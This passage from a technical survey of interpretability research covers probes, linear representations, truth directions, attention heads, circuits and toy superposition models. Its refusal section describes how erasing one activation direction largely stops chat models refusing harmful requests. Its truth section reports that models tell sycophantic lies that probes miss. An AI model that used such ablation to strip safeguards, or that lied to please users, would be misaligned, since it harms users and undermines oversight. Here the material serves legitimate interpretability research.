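Steering can also mislead, because a large steering coefficient α can push activations well outside the range that real inputs produce. A model may therefore respond strongly to a direction that it hardly uses without steering.

Probing researchers developed controls for some of this. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, which give every word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 93% on arbitrary labels would mostly show that it can memorise. In amnesic probing (2021), Elazar and colleagues erased a property from BERT's activations and measured the damage to its word predictions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably indicate how much the predictions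 depended on it. The survey by Barez and colleagues still covers both methods, but researchers apply them unevenly.

### From word arithmetic to a general hypothesis

The word-vector arithmetic of 2013 (king − man + woman ≈ queen) suggested that a concept such as gender might be one direction shared by many words. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on standard analogy tests, but Lee and colleagues recount that its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test. The usual scoring also raised accuracy by barring the three words in the question from being the answer. Linzen showed in 2016 that without this rule, the word nearest to the result was often one of those three. The finding has carried over for some relations, including gender and plurals, but the larger test refuted it as a general claim about word relations.

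The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to whole networks. Its strong version holds that every concept a network uses is a direction, and its weak version holds that some are. The phrase became common after Elhage and colleagues used it in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers containing it that year and 447 in 2025. They also point out that nobody can refute the weak version, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. Most people who cite the hypothesis use it to justify a method. The survey lists 38 papers that do this and only two that test the hypothesis statistically.

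A probe's result can depend on how the researcher words the concept. In OthelloGPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying whether a square held a black or a white piece. Accuracy reached 99% when they instead classified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A researcher who had tried only black and white would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. The training data also matters. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear relations between subjects and objects that often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

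Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that the directions for unrelated concepts were at right angles, which looked like evidence of tidy organisation. Golechha and Nandi then observed that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues would have caught this if they had compared their results with random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had done for neurons eleven years earlier. Guo and colleagues (2025) did include a control. They compared real pairings of attributes and activations with shuffled ones, much as a control task does, and found more linear structure in the real pairings.

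A concept stored linearly may still be hard to read linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear methods can recover. The layer with three concepts in two neurons, where the readings interfered, is a small example of this difficulty.

### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA models simple statements, for example about which country a city is in, and found that the models' activations for true and false statements separated along a direction. A direction found on one topic often separated true from false statements on another. Adding such a direction to the activations could make a model treat false statements as true.

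Probes trained to detect truth can fail on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On the same facts with "not" added, they scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, getting almost every comparison backwards. They had probably learned to detect whether the things named in a sentence go together, regardless of the "not". The problem went away in the middle layers, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represented truth more consistently under negation.

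In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far such probes transfer, using true and false claims of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But it failed on two other sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on each. In one, the model told sycophantic lies, abandoning its own answer for one that a self-described expert preferred. In the other, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so telling the truth went against expectations.

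A probe trained on all the data together did well in every domain, so there was a shared direction that the narrower probes had missed. To look for others, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and erased its direction before training the next. The first five directions worked in every domain. After erasing the shared directions, they still found some that separated true from false in one domain but did little better than guessing in the rest.

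They also found that ordinary angles between directions are misleading. Plain cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A weighted version explained 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the formula gives little weight to directions along which the activations barely vary. The data varied along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can therefore look almost perpendicular and still rank statements in nearly the same order.

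Steering gave weaker results. On 1,024 factual questions put to a smaller Llama model, the domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered it by about 7%. Neither change is large enough to alter many answers, and the general direction may have done worse because sycophancy data was mixed into it.

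The 2023 result has held up for factual statements. Ying and colleagues describe a range of truth directions, some general and some narrow, instead of a single one, and their sycophancy result shows that a probe trained on facts won't catch every kind of lie. The probe trained on all domains had already seen sycophantic lies in training. Its scores are therefore less reassuring than they look, since new kinds of lies may not be in any dataset. Further training of the model can also make probes less effective. Factual probes scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model but 0.62 in the chat version.

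### One refusal direction, or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting its mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results are much better evidence that the direction affects refusal than a probe could provide.

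But "a single direction" might mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that there is only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with all λᵢ ≥ 0

controls refusal. The search found sets of up to five vectors in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. An optimiser that hunts for control may find routes that a model seldom takes on its own, so five is not a count of the refusal mechanisms.

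*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 categories and computes a direction for each. The directions differed, with typical cosines of 0.4–0.6 between them, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Plain cosines may exaggerate the differences, as they did for truth. Based on sparse autoencoders, the paper explains its results by a shared core of refusal features plus others that shape the style of each kind of refusal. Arditi and colleagues' practical finding therefore still holds, but these studies refute the interpretation that a single direction is all that handles refusal in the model.

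### Circles, spirals and multiplied vectors

Some concepts do not fit on a line at all. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. In idealised form, day d, numbered from 0 to 6, sits at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

and moving three days ahead is a rotation of about 154 degrees. Projecting the circle onto a line folds it flat, so that days from opposite sides can land together. A linear probe for Tuesday still works, because no other day lies as far out in Tuesday's direction. Seven excellent probes could therefore miss the circle entirely. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday is also a bad idea, since the path cuts across the middle, where there are no days.

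Other studies in Lee and colleagues' survey report that models represent the numbers used in addition as spirals. In a GRU, an older type of network that reads text in order, a token's position determined the length of its vector, not its direction. Latitude and longitude are a less clear case. They can be read along straight directions in language models, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that a position on such a scale is different from the presence of a concept, and may not add and scale as the hypothesis requires. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong hypothesis is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but that many concepts are close enough to linear over a useful range. The counterexamples refute the strong version of the hypothesis but not the weak one, partly because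 the weak version is such a modest claim.

Word order causes a different difficulty, because a plain sum of word vectors discards it. McCoy and colleagues tested an older proposal from cognitive science in which a network multiplies a vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role), then adds the products:

h ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which produces a grid. Let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the grids have these columns:

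| Sentence | First column | Second column | Plain sum of the two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

They fitted this equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, then replaced the model's own activations for the input with the equation's output. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. They also edited single pairs. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then answered as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, 90.3% had the intended effect.

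A plain sum could also distinguish "cats as subject" from "cats as object" if the model had a separate direction for each. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some word-role pairs out when they fitted the equation. If the pairs had unrelated directions, the equation would place the missing words no better than chance, which is one in six with three missing pairs. It did far better than that in most of their small networks and on whole-sentence activations in large ones. This is good evidence that the product is a real unit in these tasks. However, the researchers chose the roles by hand and used sentences built from templates, so ordinary prose remains untested.

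### What directions gave up, and the J-lens

Researchers can inspect every neuron in a layer of 10,000, but they cannot inspect every direction, because the layer has infinitely many. Probing covers only the concepts that somebody thought to label, whereas researchers could find a Spider-Man neuron without looking for one. The shift to directions also discarded the neuron's link to the network's own nonlinearity. Most probes read the residual stream, where the architecture gives no direction special status, so when two datasets yield different "truth" directions, researchers cannot use the network's design to choose between them.

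The J-lens restores a fixed list by borrowing the model's vocabulary. It comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented to a wider audience in July. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The derivative measures how a tiny change to the residual stream at position t alters the final layer at that position or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts keeps the effects that recur across contexts. Multiplying this average, J_ℓ, by W_U, the matrix that converts final vectors into token scores, gives one direction per token. A strong reading for "spider" means that similar activations tend to make the model write "spider", now or later.

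Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the readings for "spider" and "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A broader test reused one swap across several questions, such as France's capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

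The same study includes an unusually clear example of information that is present but unused. When Claude was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its readout at similar rates whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer about a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish after the swap.

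Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the global workspace, which in neuroscientific theory is a small shared store that makes information available to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Their proposed workspace spans roughly the layers from 38% to 92% of the way through the model, holds about 25 active directions at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. The lens works only for concepts with a single-token name.

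Part of the result follows from the method, because a tool that selects directions by their average effect on output will favour those with large, consistent effects. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) derives this preference for the lens, which picks out directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer and act consistently across positions and contexts. The results of the reasoning experiments are harder to attribute to the method. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, so the representation of "spider" was not just an encoding of the answer, "8".

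Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expects many false positives and recommends the tool more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. His team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced the multilingual results and a test involving typos, but not the poetry or arithmetic results, perhaps because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model. The results on multi-step questions seemed to replicate until the team found that swapping the answer directly worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely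 related. The basic readout therefore works on another company's model, but the claim that it exposes steps of reasoning there still needs a harder test.

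## Intervention experiments on attention heads and circuits

Researchers have to search for directions, but a transformer has a small, fixed set of attention heads. BERT base and GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, each have 144. Researchers can switch heads off one at a time. They can also draw a head's attention weights, which set how much information the head takes from each position, as lines between words. These drawings are easy to read, and much of the early work on heads relied on them.

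### Heads that track grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether the attention patterns in the drawings matched grammar. For each word, they took the other word to which a head in BERT gave the most weight as that head's prediction. They checked the predictions against newspaper text with its grammar marked up, and compared them with a rule that always picked the word a fixed distance away. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

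| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| "the" or "a" and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Nobody had trained BERT on grammar labels. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores a little, but luck doesn't explain the 47-point gap for direct objects. The last two rows show that some seemingly specialized heads did no better than counting words, and that no single head handled grammar as a whole. A probe that combined all the heads' attention weights with word vectors attached 77% of words correctly, so BERT's knowledge of sentence structure is spread over many heads.

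In the same study, more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates passages of text, but gradients showed that changing this attention hardly affected the output. A large attention weight therefore doesn't always mean a large effect. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the marker when its function doesn't apply, as when the direct-object head processes a word that isn't a noun.

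### Does attention explain anything?

By then, researchers were disputing a simpler use of attention weights, which was to highlight the words "responsible" for an answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, an older design than the transformer. One network gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative, with high attention weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace substituted weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score stayed at 0.01. Across most of their datasets, the learned weights also correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting it.

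Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained network had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each review, and with 179 words in an average review, many different sets of weights can produce the same single-number output. Some of the tasks also didn't need attention. On one set of news articles, the model scored 0.960 on F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms, with equal weights for every word and 0.964 with learned weights.

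Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original model with different attention weights. They compared the two sets of weights by using each in a simple classifier that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered. But on hospital records about anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

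These numbers don't settle the debate, and the 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* judged it unlikely to end soon.

The general claim that a large attention weight shows which word caused the answer has been refuted, but later work has kept the milder claim that learned weights give some information about which words matter.

### Removing heads

Switching heads off gives more direct evidence about what a model needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from a translation model one at a time. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those eight cases the translations improved. This doesn't show that the other 88 could all be removed together, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone changes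 little. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, performance held up until about 20% were gone in the translation model and 40% in BERT, then fell sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

total loss = translation loss + λ × (expected number of open gates)

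Raising λ closes more gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points from about 30. The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking verbs to their objects.

The extra training explains much of the difference between the two studies. As gates closed, some functions moved to other heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The experiment therefore shows that ten encoder heads can be enough, but it doesn't show that the original model made no use of the other 38. The basic finding is that trained transformers can lose many heads with little effect on performance. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reproduces it in a simplified mathematical model, where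 the network needs about one head for each hidden feature of the data.

### The attention-only framework

All of these studies described where heads attend. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, also worked out what heads copy. For a head at position i drawing on position j, with residual-stream vectors h, slightly simplified:

score_ij = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j)

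output_i = Σⱼ A_ij W_O W_V h_j

A_ij is the attention weight computed from these scores. The matrices W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head attends to, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies and how it writes the result. A plot of attention weights shows only A, so it omits what the head copies and writes.

Elhage and colleagues kept the mathematics manageable by training tiny transformers with no MLP layers. In a one-layer model of this kind, the score of each possible next token is the sum of a direct contribution from the current token and one contribution from each head. Each head acts as a huge table of patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the score of some next token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head might raise the score of "mind".

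This account predicts specific mistakes. Where a head looks depends on both the earlier token and the current one, but what it adds depends only on the earlier token. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers often found such errors in the weights. They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied earlier tokens. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table of what one head copies has 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared their understanding of the model to that of a person who knows how to query a large database.

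### How an induction head works

With two layers, heads in the second layer can use the results of heads in the first. In the small models, this mainly produced induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. For example, given the tokens A B C A, the model should predict B.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about A from position 1 to position 2. Position 2 now holds "B, preceded by A".
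2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms a query from the current token, A.
3. The head computes its keys from the "preceded by" information, so the query matches position 2. It doesn't match position 1, although A itself is there.
4. The head copies B from position 2 and raises its score as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with random tokens repeated three times, which ordinary word-order statistics could not help to predict. The heads' weights also fitted the account. A plot of the induction head's attention would show position 4 attending to position 2, but the cause is a different head one layer earlier. At least in these models, attention weights are easy to interpret when heads act alone but can mislead when one head feeds another, which is a more precise answer to the 2019 dispute.

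Elhage and colleagues later corrected a programming error that affected their diagram of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit was more complicated than the four steps above. The mechanism has carried over, and several other groups reproduced the general results.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

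In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to do better on later text, without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, and tested this on 34 models, using more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

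Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the measure rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never improved much.

Timing alone can't rule out a common cause, so they changed the architecture. In the altered models, each head could blend the key k at one position with the key before it:

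k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests a modified transformer that mixes each token's attention key with the previous token's key, using a weight s between 0 and 1 that is learned in training. Each key then carries information about the preceding token without a previous-token head, so even one layer can do induction. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they had not done before, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In a separate experiment, switching off induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning.

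The evidence for large models was much weaker, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, because they had not ablated their full-scale models. Those models may have learned at that moment to chain layers together in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues did find heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also matched words across English, French and German, which makes a broader role for induction heads plausible.

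*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) soon offered a rival account, describing heads that carry a compact representation of a task. Given a list of words and their opposites, for example, these heads produce a vector that can make the model give opposites in a new prompt. Some of these heads behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens, but others with a large causal effect did not.

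*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in models from 70 million to nearly 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were distinct but correlated. Ablations showed that performance on tasks taught by a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these had been induction heads earlier in training. The results contradict the popular claim that induction heads are mainly responsible for a large model's ability to learn a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning differently. A model can score better on their measure by repeating a surname that appeared 300 tokens earlier, and a head could matter greatly for that while contributing little to completing a list of opposites.

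### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, started from a behaviour and looked for everything in the model that produces it, whereas work on induction heads started from a mechanism and looked for the behaviours it explains. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", both taken before the model converts scores into probabilities.

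Wang and colleagues mainly used a form of activation patching. In the basic version, the researcher runs a second prompt in which Anna gives the drink, so that neither John nor Mary is repeated. The researcher saves one head's output from that run, inserts it into the original run and measures the logit difference again. If Mary's lead shrinks, the head was carrying information that depended on the repeated name. Wang and colleagues also patched single paths between components to find out which heads affected which others. They identified 26 heads and grouped them into seven classes.

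| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that John has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Direct the name movers away from John, the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to Mary and copy her name |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
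| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are switched off |

Switching off the three name movers does less damage than their normal contribution would suggest, because the backup heads partly compensate. Hu and colleagues cite later evidence that this compensation varies from one input to the next, so the effect of ablating a head also depends on the rest of the network.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. The first was faithfulness, meaning that the circuit alone does what the full model does. When they ablated the heads outside it, the average logit difference was 87% of the full model's 3.56. (A lead of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.) The second was completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model still match after the same further heads are removed from both. The third was minimality, meaning that every head in the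 circuit is needed. The circuit did well on many of these checks, but in a deliberate search they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, which showed that the circuit was missing something relevant.

Finding these heads by hand took a lot of work. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated much of the process with a program that starts at the output and works backwards, deleting each connection whose ablation changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. On another GPT-2 small task, comparing years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. The program makes the search faster, but researchers still have to choose the prompts, the measure of success and the kind of ablation.

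### What a faithfulness score depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks an ablation method down into six choices, including the size of the components, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and what replaces the ablated values. No two of the circuit studies it lists made the same six choices.

A circuit's score can depend on what replaces the outputs of the heads outside it. Suppose a researcher replaces each of those outputs with its average over many sentences built on the same template. The average still carries whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. If the researcher uses zeros instead, the circuit must also work out that a name comes next, and the same 26 heads may score much worse. Both scores are valid, but the second measures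 performance on a broader task.

The metric can also mislead. If name movers add 5 to Mary's lead and negative name movers subtract 2, the full model's lead is 3. A circuit that omits the negative heads has a lead of 5, or 167% of the original, so leaving out heads improves its score. Averages can also hide failures. If the model has a lead of 3 on each of two prompts and a circuit has leads of 6 and 0, their averages are the same, even though the circuit can't do the second prompt at all.

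This is a concern for the indirect-object task because *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small answers only about 80% of such prompts correctly. An account of how the model succeeds on average may not explain why it fails on the other 20%.

Changing the prompts can change the circuit. Standard methods return one circuit for a whole dataset, which assumes the model handles every example the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this with variants of the same task. A circuit found on one variant could explain another poorly, and the circuits' connections had limited overlap. The researchers propose grouping examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit in each group. These groups are hypotheses, which they test by checking whether each circuit works better on its own group than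 on the others.

Later work therefore retains the indirect-object circuit as a description of heads that contribute to this behaviour on these prompts. The claim that it is *the* mechanism GPT-2 small uses for indirect objects lacks support, and the 87% score applies to one circuit under one procedure.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with the prompts and the metric fixed, a good score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that explains the behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could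 match the network's internal states under causal tests.

Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar point in 2019, when they defended attention weights as one possible explanation. The point has more serious consequences for circuits, because an engineer who disables a harmful behaviour by removing one circuit needs to know whether another can still produce it.

How far the result extends to language models is uncertain. A larger network allows more alternatives, but its behaviour on varied text also rules out more of them than a short truth table does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises the more basic worry that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. An untrained network is therefore an obvious control for a circuit study, as random directions are for a study of neurons.

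### What the move to heads left behind

The largest omission was the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out because they had made much less progress on them, and called this a major weakness. They found most MLP neurons hard to interpret, except for some in early layers that responded to short phrases with similar meanings. The indirect-object circuit also consists entirely of attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running while they ablated heads, so the 87% includes whatever those layers contributed. Later researchers included MLP layers in their circuits.

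Circuit research also narrowed the range of text that a finding covered. Clark and colleagues had scored heads on ordinary newspaper sentences, while Wang and colleagues studied indirect objects using a few templates with the names, places and objects swapped. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, an essay on the aims of the field, describes the latter work as a detailed account of a very specific set of inputs and notes that induction heads help with a somewhat broader set.

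Circuit research mostly did not pursue the linguistic findings. Elhage and colleagues credited the earlier studies of heads, but they wanted a complete account of how a model computes its output, and they worked on models that predict the next token, whereas BERT fills in missing words and can attend in both directions. Clark and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.8% for BERT's direct-object head but never switched it off to see whether BERT needed it. The main circuit papers did not return to that head, and its causal role remains untested.

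Like neurons, some heads turned out to do more than one job. Voita and colleagues found heads that linked subjects to verbs and also verbs to objects. In Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, one head copied random sequences and also sorted phrases such as "June grape" and "blue pear" by type. These jobs are related, so a broader description might cover them all, but *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites newer evidence that a head's effect can depend on the context and on other heads. Researchers have kept the finding that heads specialise but given up the hope that each head would have one fixed job.

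Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the steps of a computation stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the heads that carried them out changed. A safety test tied to one specific head could therefore stop working after further training, even if the model still solved the problem in the same way.

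## Toy models and the theory of superposition

Superposition could explain the hard-to-read MLP neurons that circuit researchers had left out, but the main evidence for it was still the car-and-dog circuit of 2020. Cases like that are hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts a trained image model represents. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose concepts they had chosen.

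### The 2022 toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, each recording how strongly one concept is present. A concept is absent (zero) with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stands for concept i in the compressed layer. Multiplying by Wᵀ projects h onto each direction in turn, b adds a learned offset to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative readings with zero. Training minimises

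L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on concept i costs.

One early experiment had 20 concepts and five hidden dimensions, and each concept was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the concepts were always present, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other 15. As the concepts became rarer, the network stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, and the less important ones overlapped first. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, however rare the concepts were.

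### When overlap pays

The three vectors for car, dog and past tense, 120 degrees apart in a layer of two neurons, are enough to show why rarity matters. Suppose each concept is present (value 1) independently with probability p, and all three are equally important. One option is to give car and dog a neuron each and always guess p for past tense. Car and dog then come out perfectly, and the expected squared error on past tense is

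p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The other option is to store all three vectors, with b set to zero.

| Concepts present | Probability | Rebuilt values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − p)³ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One, e.g. car | 3p(1 − p)² | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two, e.g. car and dog | 3p²(1 − p) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | p³ | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

Multiplying each error by its probability and adding up gives

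0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The two costs are equal at p = 1/3.

| p | Two neurons dedicated, third concept guessed | Three overlapping vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0165 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

Overlap works very well for rare concepts but badly for common ones. The gain comes from the ReLU, which removes the negative false readings that a single concept produces. Without the ReLU, the same three vectors would have a loss of at least 1.5p(1 − p), which is worse than dedicated neurons at every p.

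The exact threshold depends on the readings having no offset. Adding an offset of about 0.18 to each reading lowers the loss of the overlapping vectors at p = 1/3 from 0.22 to 0.16, so a network that learns its offsets would switch to overlapping vectors while the concepts were still somewhat more common than this threshold requires.

More generally, as p falls, a different arrangement begins to give the lowest loss at a definite point, and the best solution jumps to it. Elhage and colleagues mapped such jumps for two concepts in a single dimension, varying how rare the concepts were and how much the second one mattered. The network ignored the second concept, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The researchers called this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

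### Triangles, pentagons and opposite pairs

With 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, the researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each concept had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. In the triangle, each concept's D is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, which matches two dimensions shared equally among three concepts. The measured values of D clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which have eight corners). The directions spread out much as electrons confined to the surface of a sphere would. When the researchers made the concept at one corner of a pentagon rarer, its neighbours moved towards it, until the pentagon suddenly collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare concept.

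These shapes have been shown only in toy models. Elhage and colleagues suspected they were "too elegant to be true" of real networks, where concepts differ in rarity and importance and tend to occur together.

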